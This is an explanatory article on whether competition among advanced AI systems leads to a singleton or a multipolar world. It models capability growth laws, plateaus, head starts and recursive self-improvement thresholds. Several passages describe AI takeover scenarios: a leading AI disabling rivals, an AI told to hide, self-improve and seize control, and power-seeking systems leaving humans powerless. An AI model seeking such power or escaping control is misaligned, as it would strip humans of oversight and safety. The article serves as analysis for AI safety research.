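# Singleton or multipolar outcomes when advanced AI systems have different capability limits

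## Singletons, multipolar outcomes and capability limits

Several companies and governments are developing advanced AI systems at the same time. AI safety researchers ask whether this race could end in a singleton, where one system or the people who command it control the world, or in a multipolar outcome, where several systems hold power side by side. The answer depends partly on how far and how fast each system can improve. A system may have a capability limit, which is a bound on its improvement. This can be a plateau it cannot pass or a kind of growth it cannot reach, such as growth in which every gain speeds up the next. If rival systems have different limits, the first to pull ahead may not stay ahead, and the one with the highest limit may not survive long enough to reach it.

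For years most writers on the subject expected a singleton. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) traces that expectation to the field's early days and to the period when OpenAI was years ahead of everyone else. Now that many labs are close competitors, more people expect several AIs to coexist. But the essay points out that the singleton view also predicts a close race, so the race is little evidence against it.

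### What the terms mean

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

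A singleton under this definition need not be an AI. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than the best humans) that no other entity could threaten. Bostrom also counts a world without any ruler if all its advanced cultures share the same basic values and so act as one. A singleton can contain many independent agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it can be good, bad or neutral. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as better surveillance that could help one form. He offers this as an opinion, and extrapolating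 from human history gives only weak support for a forecast about machines.

One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must have an effective counter to every possible move by its opponents. Under either definition the advantage is relative. A technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI that wrecked civilisation and itself would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

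Some recent writers see the advantage mainly as a way to end the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a holder that stops every other AI programme by threat or military action. But having the advantage is distinct from forming a singleton. States could form a singleton by treaty without any of them being dominant beforehand, and a country able to dominate might choose not to.

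"Multipolar" comes from international relations, where it describes a system with more than two centres of power, as distinct from one or two. Some people use it for anything with more than one, as an EA Forum (2021) entry on polarity notes, and AI writers mostly do the same. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome multipolar if several superintelligences shape the future through cooperation or conflict. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds the conditions that no AI can destroy or control the others and that the situation stays stable for a significant time. Under these conditions, a world with five AI systems is not a multipolar outcome if one of them could disable the other four next month.

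*Paths to singleton*, which attempts to map the disagreements in this field, argues that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but a singleton would never turn back, because it would have both the motive and the means to suppress every newcomer. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, for instance if surveillance becomes good enough. If the stronger claim is right, a singleton forming at any point would end coexistence permanently.

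### Four ways in which AI systems can differ

Two AI systems can differ in when they start, how fast they improve, where they plateau, and whether they can reach runaway growth. Saying that one lab is "ahead" can easily obscure these differences. The usual route to runaway growth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, so that gains lead to further gains.

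Savings accounts illustrate the difference. Ann deposits 1,000 in an account that adds a flat 100 every year. Five years later, Ben deposits 1,000 in an account that pays 7% a year, compounded. Years in the table are counted from Ann's deposit, and the terms vary.

| Change to the terms | Who has more money |
|---|---|
| None | Ann until year 23, Ben from then on |
| Ben earns 5% instead of 7% | Ann until year 37, Ben from then on |
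| Ben's account stops growing at 3,000 | Ann throughout |
| Same cap, but Ben starts on the same day as Ann | Ben from year 11 to year 20, Ann before and after |
| No cap, and Ann's account also compounds at 7% | Ann throughout, by about 40% once Ben has started |

Under the original terms, Ann's head start keeps her ahead for two decades, and then Ben overtakes her. A lower rate for Ben delays this, and a cap can prevent it. In the fourth row, Ben has more money for nine years but still finishes second. The head start itself lasts forever only in the last row, where both accounts grow by the same rule. The comparison leaves out conflict and competition, because one savings account can't take money from another or compete with it for deposits.

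*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* applies most of these distinctions to an AI that wants to become a singleton. Its main condition is that the AI's capability doubles in much less time than the AI's lead over its closest rival. If each successor takes three to six months to train, a leader with a six-month head start completes only one or two rounds before the rival begins, so it does not get far ahead. A decisive strategic advantage is harder to reach if growth levels off, although levelling off far above every rival would be enough. However, the essay mostly assumes that rivals follow the same growth curve from different starting dates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, which weighs a rival's lag against the time that attack and defence take, similarly gives every AI the same take-off time. These simplifications no longer apply when AIs have different capability limits.

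Rapid AI progress does not by itself produce a singleton. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "take-off" for the transition from a lower level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. He distinguishes a fast take-off from a concentrated one, in which one actor ends up with far more powerful AI than anybody else. A take-off can be fast without putting any actor far ahead, and it can be fast for reasons unrelated to AI self-improvement.

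### Capability, market share and control

A company can have the most capable AI, the most customers or the power to overrule everyone else without having the other two. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives the firm Graphite's estimate of ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions across six AI chatbots in September 2026. Three months earlier, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported a share of less than half, with more consumers choosing Google's Gemini. ChatGPT's share is unlikely to have grown that much in three months, so the two figures almost certainly count different things. Neither figure measures how capable the underlying models are, and neither share gives OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the power to stop Google from training the next Gemini.

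A lead in capability can also fail to bring control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but Wu cites its early lead as one that never became dominance because the gap to the Soviet Union was too small. Wu also argues that a rival needs only the means to resist, which usually take less time to acquire than the means to dominate, but supports the claim about what is usual with only one or two historical examples. Carlsmith argues more generally that the success of an AI's bid for power depends on the opposition it meets as well as on its own ability. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may still lose to large human organisations with good tools, including AI.

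### Which outcome is safer

Safety researchers disagree about whether humans should hope for a singleton, which is a separate question from whether one is likely. The answer affects what they should work on. According to *Paths to singleton*, the priority in a singleton world is to give one AI values fully compatible with human existence, whereas a multipolar world may need institutions that keep rewarding cooperation among many agents, including humans.

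Bostrom lists considerations for and against a singleton. A good singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. But if a singleton went wrong, there would be no outside states to overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, as there are when a single state goes wrong today.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. Humans can have either one superintelligence that has defeated all the others or a large population of superintelligences. The single superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas in the large population, by the law of large numbers, about 10% of the members are aligned. They would choose the population, since a tenth of the most powerful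 agents would then advocate for humans. Humans might also gain some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do.

If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10% for a single AI. But this result depends heavily on independence. If developers all train their systems in similar ways, the AIs may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and then having twenty gives no better chance of an aligned AI than having one. Carlsmith notes that safety-relevant properties can be correlated across systems even when developers do not coordinate.

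Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome, but they caution that superintelligences that fought one another for a long time could destroy humanity as a bystander, even if many of the combatants were aligned. They concede that if lasting conflict is likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. They do not estimate how likely such conflict is.

A world of many AIs has another advantage over a singleton, which has to be aligned on the first attempt. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that with many systems, people can learn from a faulty one and do better with its successors. The essay's example is GPT-4. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align it without having seen it, but a few years of trial and error on earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

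Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, also ranks competition above monopoly, using an economic model in which misaligned superintelligences want what humans produce. When several compete, humans can flee from a greedy one to a rival, so each has reason to take less. Humans fare worse under a monopolist because they cannot flee, though a patient monopolist still leaves them enough to keep producing. These results assume that humans keep making something the AI wants, and a system that could produce everything for itself would have no such reason for restraint.

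Different numbers support the opposite view. If each AI independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one in a hundred is dangerous is about 63%. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts similar trouble even if alignment succeeds, because the first aligned AIs will probably obey whoever controls them. As systems capable of recursive self-improvement spread, someone would eventually order one to hide, improve itself and take over. The first to attack would probably win, so waiting would be dangerous for everybody. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine participants, and allows that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might be survivable for a time. Carlsmith makes the milder claim that more actors raise the risk of some failure, but he notes that competition among pharmaceutical companies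 has not necessarily meant a race to the bottom on safety.

The two sides disagree about how much harm one bad AI can do. If attack is no easier than defence, a well-behaved majority can contain a rogue system, much as a society contains its criminals, and safety depends on the share of AIs that are aligned. But if one attacker can do irreversible damage before anyone responds, the danger comes from the worst system, and each new system adds to the risk. Nobody has measured the balance between attack and defence for superintelligent systems.

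*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* is sympathetic to the multipolar case but takes seriously a slower problem that would remain even if a rogue AI were contained. Competition may favour AIs that put everything into their own expansion over AIs that spend some effort helping humans, so a population that starts out aligned could drift out of alignment. An aligned AI strong enough to disable the others could prevent this, but the safeguards people would build to stop a misaligned AI from doing the same would also hinder the aligned one.

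Carlsmith thinks the danger could arise in either outcome. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world, and humans could likewise be powerless under many AIs of comparable strength that compete and bargain among themselves. Whether there is one AI in charge or a hundred, he would call the human position tenuous once nearly all the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth.

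## How growth laws widen or close a lead

A growth law is the rule that gives a system's speed of improvement at each level of capability. It has a large effect on whether a head start grows or shrinks. Many models of AI self-improvement use some version of this law:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

Here S is capability, dS/dt is how fast it rises, and β (beta) is the returns exponent. If β is zero, doubling a system's capability doubles its speed of improvement, which gives exponential growth. If β is positive, doubling capability less than doubles that speed, which gives slower than exponential growth. If β is negative, growth is faster than exponential.

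*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the formula to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 modelled how a society's stock of ideas grows. His β is positive because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), an influential argument for runaway growth, Yudkowsky called on researchers to write down growth curves for self-improving AI and check them against history, though he made his own case mostly in words.

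### Two systems with the same growth law

Take two systems that follow this law and have no effect on each other. The leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the follower with 1.0. A system that starts at S₀ is at (S₀^β + βt)^(1/β) at time t, or S₀e^t if β is zero.

| β | Leader ÷ follower at t = 0 | At t = 3 | At t = 10 | Follower's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.098 |
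| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| −0.3 | 1.10 | 3.0 | None (both have diverged) | 0.094 |

The last row shows finite-time divergence, in which modeled growth becomes infinite at a definite date. The leader reaches that point at t = 3.24 and the follower at t = 3.33. The ratio between them is 3 at t = 3, 58 at t = 3.2 and infinite at t = 3.24. Yet the follower is only 0.094 time units behind, or about five weeks if one unit is a year. In every row, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader does. Whether an infinite ratio matters depends on what the leader can do in those five weeks.

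Ratios also depend on the scale used to measure capability, whereas lags do not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess Elo ratings, which are the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in strength. If the capabilities in the middle row were on a logarithmic scale, the ratio would shrink towards 1 even though the systems were the same. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so a forecast that one AI will be "ten times as capable" as another means little unless the forecaster specifies the measure.

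Nobody expects real capability to become infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a divergence as a sign that the model stops applying before that date. One likely reason is that AI systems improve in rounds that take time. If the rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so no growth law of this kind can produce a divergence. If the systems in the last row improve once per unit of time, adding S^1.3 each round, their ratio at t = 3 is 1.16, compared with 3.0 under the continuous law. At t = 5, when both would already have diverged under that law, the ratio is 1.25.

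Growth diverges only if each round of improvement shortens fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, which seems very unlikely for chip design or model training. But growth can be faster than exponential without diverging. The ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's then keeps rising but is finite at any given time.

### When the growth laws differ

A head start matters much less if the systems have different capability limits. Suppose the leader cannot get beyond β = 0.5 while the follower can grow exponentially. If the follower starts at 1.0 and the leader at 1.1, the follower overtakes at t = 0.59 and is about 600 times as capable by t = 10. Even if the leader starts at 10, the follower overtakes it at t = 3.1. A faster growth law eventually overcomes any head start, provided both systems can keep growing and the leader doesn't stop the follower first.

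Automating research is one way a lab might change its growth law. In Jones's model, the speed of progress also depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers the case where AIs are the researchers and S measures how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling S doubles AI labour, so the returns exponent falls from β to β − λ. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, the exponent becomes −0.3, which moves the lab from the top row of the table to the bottom row even though ideas are as hard to find as before. A rival that still relies on a fixed number of human researchers stays in the top row.

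*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research sectors that contribute to one another's progress, and adds an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a divergence within six years. This result bears on whether β can turn negative, but not on whether one lab would reach that point much earlier than another.

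### Plateaus

Growth that looks exponential at first often flattens out later. The standard equation for this is logistic growth:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K)

The system starts out growing at a rate close to r, slows as it approaches its ceiling K, and never passes it. The ceiling could come from the hardware, the training data or the algorithm.

Suppose an early system has a ceiling of 8, while a late system starts at 1.0 and has a ceiling of 10. In the table, r is 1 unless the first column gives a different speed.

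| Conditions | Early system's largest lead | Late system overtakes at | Late ÷ early in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system starts at 1.1 | 1.1 | t = 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Early system starts at 4 | 4.0 | t = 3.4 | 1.25 |
| Early system starts at 1.1, late system grows at a quarter of the speed | 3.2 | t = 14.3 | 1.25 |

The final ratio is always 10/8, the ratio of the two ceilings, regardless of head starts and growth rates. So unequal ceilings lead to lasting domination only if their ratio exceeds the ratio that domination requires. If a system must be three times as capable as a rival to dominate it, the two can coexist with ceilings of 10 and 8 but not with ceilings of 10 and 3.

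But the systems have to survive until they reach their ceilings. In the third row, the early system is briefly more than three times as capable as the late one, and it could use that period to disable its rival before the rival reaches its higher ceiling. Coexistence requires the ratio to stay below the threshold while the systems are growing as well as after they reach their ceilings. No one knows what the threshold is for advanced AI, and it probably varies with the means of attack.

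The climb to a plateau can also be faster than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible sequence in which AI first shortens the research cycle, which raises the growth rate, until the cycle cannot get any shorter. Capability then grows exponentially at machine speed before it levels off. In this sequence, a leader could be far ahead in the middle and only slightly ahead, or behind, at the end.

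### Competition for a fixed total

The systems discussed so far grow without interfering with each other. Biologists have worked out what the same growth laws do when replicators, which are molecules or organisms that copy themselves, compete while sharing a fixed total. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) cites two of the original papers, Eörs Szathmáry's "Simple growth laws and selection consequences" and his paper with Gladkih on coexistence among self-copying molecules.

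In the usual setup, a vessel keeps the total amount constant by washing out some of the mixture as new molecules form. Any kind of molecule that grows more slowly than the average loses share. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) gives the outcome for any number of competitors. If growth is slower than exponential, they all survive. If it is exponential, only the fittest survives. If it is faster than exponential, the competitor that starts ahead wins, even against a somewhat more efficient rival.

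The chemistry helps to explain the first case. *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017) describes how a molecule can act as a template for a copy that then sticks to it. If most pairs stay together, growth is proportional to the square root of the amount present (β = 0.5). The more common a kind is, the more slowly it grows per molecule, so a rare kind can recover before it disappears. If one kind copies itself at a rate of 1.1 and another at 1.0, they settle at about 55% and 45% of the total. *What it takes to solve the Origin(s) of Life* (2023) reports that early experiments with self-copying RNA found this kind of growth.

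Under exponential growth, the slower kind does not grow any faster when it becomes rare. The faster kind's 10% advantage therefore compounds until the slower kind disappears, no matter how common it was at first.

Growth is faster than exponential when two molecules must meet to make a third, or when animals must find a mate, so being common is itself an advantage. With β = −1, the kind with the higher product of copying rate and starting share wins, so a kind with a rate of 1.0 and 55% of the total beats one with a rate of 1.1 and 45%. *The monetary growth order* (2012) calls this "survival of the most common" and compares it with increasing returns in an economy. A kind that starts ahead can still lose to one that copies itself faster. With β = −0.3, a kind with a rate of 1.0 needs a starting share at least 37% larger than its rival's to beat a rate of 1.1.

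Applying these results to AI requires a further assumption about what the systems share. A slower exponential grower falls ever further behind but keeps growing in absolute terms, unless the total is fixed, in which case it shrinks towards nothing. The world's stock of chips and electricity is not fixed, and a more capable AI might also win a larger share of it, which would need a separate model. In the replicator equation, a falling share leads to extinction only because the total is fixed, so a falling market share should not by itself be treated as extinction.

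### How a six-month lag can become decisive

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an accelerating take-off can turn an ordinary head start into a decisive strategic advantage. Even if a follower stays six months behind, the leader's advantage increases as growth speeds up. If capability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. For a six-month lead, that ratio is 1.26 when capability doubles every 18 months, 4 when it doubles every three months, and 64 when it doubles every month.

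Yudkowsky gives an example of accelerating growth. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not trust these numbers as a forecast, but under them a rival that starts six months later has doubled its speed only twice when the leader's speed becomes infinite. If no doubling can take less than a month, the leader's advantage stops growing at about 64-fold, which might still be more than enough to form a singleton.

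In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, a late spike in ability turns a seven-day lead into a very large one. The leading AI can then shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. He thinks high enough returns would produce a singleton almost regardless of other conditions. In his deliberately implausible extreme example, a simple trick gives an AI superintelligence within five seconds, and no rival would find the same trick in that time.

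Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because the length of take-off is the same for every AI in their simple model and so cancels out. But they convert intelligence and other resources into the time an AI needs for attack or defence, so a steep take-off can still help the leader if it lets the leader finish an attack before the follower is ready. They also interpret Bostrom's discussion of a "headwind" facing the frontrunner as an argument about the length of the lag. If followers can copy the leader's discoveries, the six-month lag may shrink.

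### Will capability double fast enough?

The formula 2^(L/D) quantifies the condition that capability must double in much less time than the lag. A lag of one doubling time gives an advantage of only a factor of 2, and a tenfold advantage requires a lag of 3.3 doubling times. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the doubling time as well as the kind of growth. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, in which the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If the reaction had multiplied by the same factor without needing these delayed neutrons, growth would still have been exponential, but the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

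Training each successor takes months, and there are other reasons to doubt that AI will meet the condition in a close race. Early arguments for runaway growth were based on the idea of an AI thinking at the speed of a processor, with billions of steps per second, but current language models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per second. Getting more chips and electricity also takes months or years, however good the AI's ideas are.

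Returns to AI research may be diminishing as well. Scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to the resources used in training, and under them each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying those resources. Better algorithms have made training more efficient at a roughly steady percentage rate, but the field has also grown rapidly, so sustaining that rate may require ever more researchers. If so, β would be positive for a constant workforce, and followers would narrow the lead.

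The evidence for this is weak. A small reduction in prediction error might bring a large gain in useful ability, so the scaling laws have the same problem of scale as Elo ratings. Computer chips are a partial counterexample. Intel spent exponentially more on research over time, as Yudkowsky notes, but its chips' computing power grew even faster. An AI also might not need a full training run for every improvement, because it could learn new skills while in use or rewrite the software around the model, which takes far less time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that such quick improvements will run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

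Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns is that one species, humans, evolved intelligence far beyond the rest. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, other species should have had time to catch up, and humans would have nearly equal competitors. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species use but which has not let any of them take over.

This is suggestive, but chimpanzees could not copy human genes. Yudkowsky himself uses copying to explain why the most advanced country does not pull ever further ahead. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. A leading AI lab is more like early humans if it keeps its discoveries secret. If they leak, its position is closer to Australia's, and a follower may catch up even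 when β is negative because it no longer has to retrace every step on its own.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that returns over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, since growth that is slow now might speed up later, and growth that is fast now might slow down. Small differences near the border between slower-than-exponential and faster-than-exponential growth have huge effects, and measurements of AI capability are rough. The length of the research cycle is easier to observe, so the paper suggests requiring leading labs to report how long they take to produce each new generation.

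## What limits self-improvement, and why limits may differ

Some limits on AI progress, such as the speed of light or the need for ideas no one has had yet, apply to every developer. Others, such as a chip shortage or a national law, apply to one developer but not its rivals. Shared limits hold everyone back equally, so rival systems will have different capability limits only if the limits specific to one developer are strong and last long enough to matter.

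### Takahashi's scenarios and constraints

Takahashi describes four long-term outcomes. In the singleton scenario, an AI keeps improving until it has a decisive strategic advantage. In the multipolar scenario, an AI could in principle gain that advantage, but treaties or other outside factors prevent any from doing so. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reach a technical limit before any can dominate. They form a network of interdependent agents that nobody can switch off, much like the internet or the power grid today. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

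Takahashi uses "multipolar" in an unusual way. His multipolar world can still turn into a singleton, for instance if a treaty collapses. His ecosystem scenario is closer to what most writers mean by a multipolar outcome, because no system in it can ever get far enough ahead to remove the others.

Six constraints determine which of these outcomes is possible.

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
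| Autonomy | Whether a machine can handle unfamiliar situations without instructions |
| Self-structure | Whether an AI can design a better AI that runs on the same computing power |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | How much computation a given amount of energy allows |
| Physical infrastructure | How fast an AI can improve the hardware it runs on |
| Relative advantage | How much an edge over rivals is worth |
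| Locality | How fast a system spread over a large area can react |

Computers are still far from the thermodynamic limit on efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a few thousand times less than a switch in a modern computer uses. Takahashi puts the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on ten watts and concludes that physics allows a machine to match it. Going far beyond the brain would take a lot of energy on conventional hardware, although quantum or reversible computers might avoid the limit.

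Hardware is a more immediate constraint. Developing chips that exploit new physical effects requires experiments, and an experiment takes as long as the process it studies. Simulations often don't help, because simulating matter in enough detail to discover something new about it is usually slower than observing it directly.

Distance makes it harder for one AI to act quickly everywhere. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, so a compact local rival can react sooner. An AI could station copies of itself around the world, but the copies would then have to agree on what to do, and theorems about distributed computing show that there are limits to how quickly they can do that reliably. Takahashi infers that running more copies can't increase an AI's advantage indefinitely.

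### Why more computing power may bring little advantage

Takahashi's constraint on relative advantage is the limit most directly relevant to whether one AI can dominate others. To beat its rivals reliably, an AI has to predict their actions and the consequences. Many prediction problems get exponentially harder as they get bigger. Suppose an AI plans by checking every possible sequence of moves, with ten options at each step. With a trillion checks, it can see 12 steps ahead. A rival with ten times the computing power can see 13 steps ahead, and seeing 24 would take a trillion times the first AI's computing power.

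If most problems are like this, a small advantage in computing power helps very little, and an AI needs orders of magnitude more than anyone else to be safe from being outwitted. Takahashi thinks an AI could gain that lead in two ways, by taking control of most of the world's computing resources or by redesigning its own hardware so effectively that its initial advantage grows exponentially.

This argument has some problems. The returns to computing power are logarithmic only if the difficulty grows exponentially. If the work instead grows with the cube of a problem's size, eight times the computing power can handle a problem twice as large. Good planners also don't check every sequence, so a better algorithm may help far more than additional chips. And even if foresight grows only with the logarithm of computing power, the chance of winning may rise much faster. A chess player who reliably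 sees one move further than an otherwise equal opponent will win many more games than they lose.

Takahashi also allows an exception for lucky leads. He assumes that technology spreads and imbalances of power eventually even out, but this takes time. An AI that happens to get a nearly decisive lead may be able to make it decisive before its rivals catch up. Takahashi calls this a "frozen accident", in which chance settles the outcome permanently.

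### When improvements lead to further improvements

Takahashi lists constraints but doesn't calculate how they interact. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical model of an AI developer's whole research process, including its human researchers. The model centres on a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

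- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of AI research.
- The operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- The frontier hardening, σ (sigma), is how much the improvement reduces the productivity of further research, because the easier ideas are now used up.

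Suppose an improvement could make researchers 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit is realized, leaving a 3% gain. If the improvement also makes further progress 2% harder, then R, the ratio of the gain to the added difficulty, is 1.5. Each gain leads to a larger one when R is above 1, while the effects of each gain die away when R is below 1.

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. With no delay, the returns exponent β from the growth equation is σ − χa. So R is above 1 exactly when β is negative, and the leader's ratio to a follower on the same path then grows.

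Money, staff and chips affect the speed of research, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change R. A poor lab with R above 1 could progress slowly at first and still overtake a rich, fast-moving lab with R below 1, if both continued for long enough without reaching a ceiling. A steep benchmark curve is therefore not evidence of runaway growth, and a lab's R could rise above 1 without anyone noticing at first.

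Amplification also takes time, because a lab has to build an improvement into a working system before the improvement can help with research. Each such cycle can multiply a small lead by at most R. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a 10% lead in efficiency can grow to at most 21% after six months and 46% after a year. A lab can get past this limit by shortening its cycles, but not by adding chips. A rival with the same R and three-month cycles could amplify its gains twice as often.

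### Why a runaway phase ends

Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a frontier X, the most capability its methods can deliver. In his model, hardening is σ = h/(X − x), where x is current capability and h sets how quickly research gets harder. As x approaches X, σ goes to infinity while the recursive gain stays finite, so R falls towards zero and any runaway phase has to end. Burtsev proves this from his assumptions, but whether real AI research has such a frontier is an open question. A breakthrough could also move the frontier outwards and start another runaway phase.

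Burtsev simulates five cases to see how much the feedback matters. He places the frontier at 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across a broad range of tasks) at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. He sets h to 2 and the delay to six months. Closure starts at 50% and rises with capability. These settings determine the highest R in the table.

| Scenario | Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
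|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak runaway | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback speeds up progress a lot even when it is too weak to cause runaway growth. In the smooth scaling scenario, R stays well below 1, yet ASI arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. In the weak runaway scenario, R is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. This runaway phase ends well before AGI, but the lab keeps the progress it made.

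The last column matters for rivals. Suppose a follower is on the same path as the leader but six months behind. In the rapid transition, the leader reaches ASI before the follower reaches AGI, whereas in the transient takeoff, the follower reaches AGI more than two years before the leader reaches ASI. So the same lag could be decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on how strong the feedback is.

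The dates themselves don't mean much, because Burtsev chose the baseline speed to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050 and chose the thresholds for illustration. He had no measurements of the recursive gain or of how quickly research gets harder.

### Labs that cross the threshold together

Labs also learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev gives each lab a reproduction number for its own improvements and another number for each lab it learns from. These numbers form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole network. If that is above 1, the network can have runaway growth even if every lab is below 1 on its own.

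If two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and learn from each other with a strength of 0.5, their combined reproduction number is 1.2, so together they can sustain runaway growth that neither could sustain alone. Under the same equations, the gap between them has a reproduction number of 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. The gap therefore shrinks while both labs accelerate, which is about as favourable to coexistence as runaway growth can get.

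But this depends on both labs learning from each other. If only one does, the network's reproduction number stays at 0.7, because an improvement never returns to the lab that made it.

Burtsev simulates three networks with different assumptions:

| Network | Research effort | Cycle | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs that share little | Baseline | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
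| Open ecosystem with strong sharing | 20% below baseline | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition with uneven sharing | 20% above baseline | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The gap between the closed labs gradually widens because the leader starts exactly at the threshold and the other two start below it. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI fastest, despite putting in the least effort. Burtsev picked these numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so they aren't evidence of whether openness would speed up real AI research. But they show that secrecy can slow the field down while making one lab's lead last longer.

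### Has AI research crossed the threshold?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition and try to measure it. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve for each percentage increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find
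- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient

Like Burtsev's R, the product measures the strength of the feedback relative to the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

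The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which would put the product at 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true product over that period may be even lower. But they also expect newer models to add more per point than older ones did, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase.

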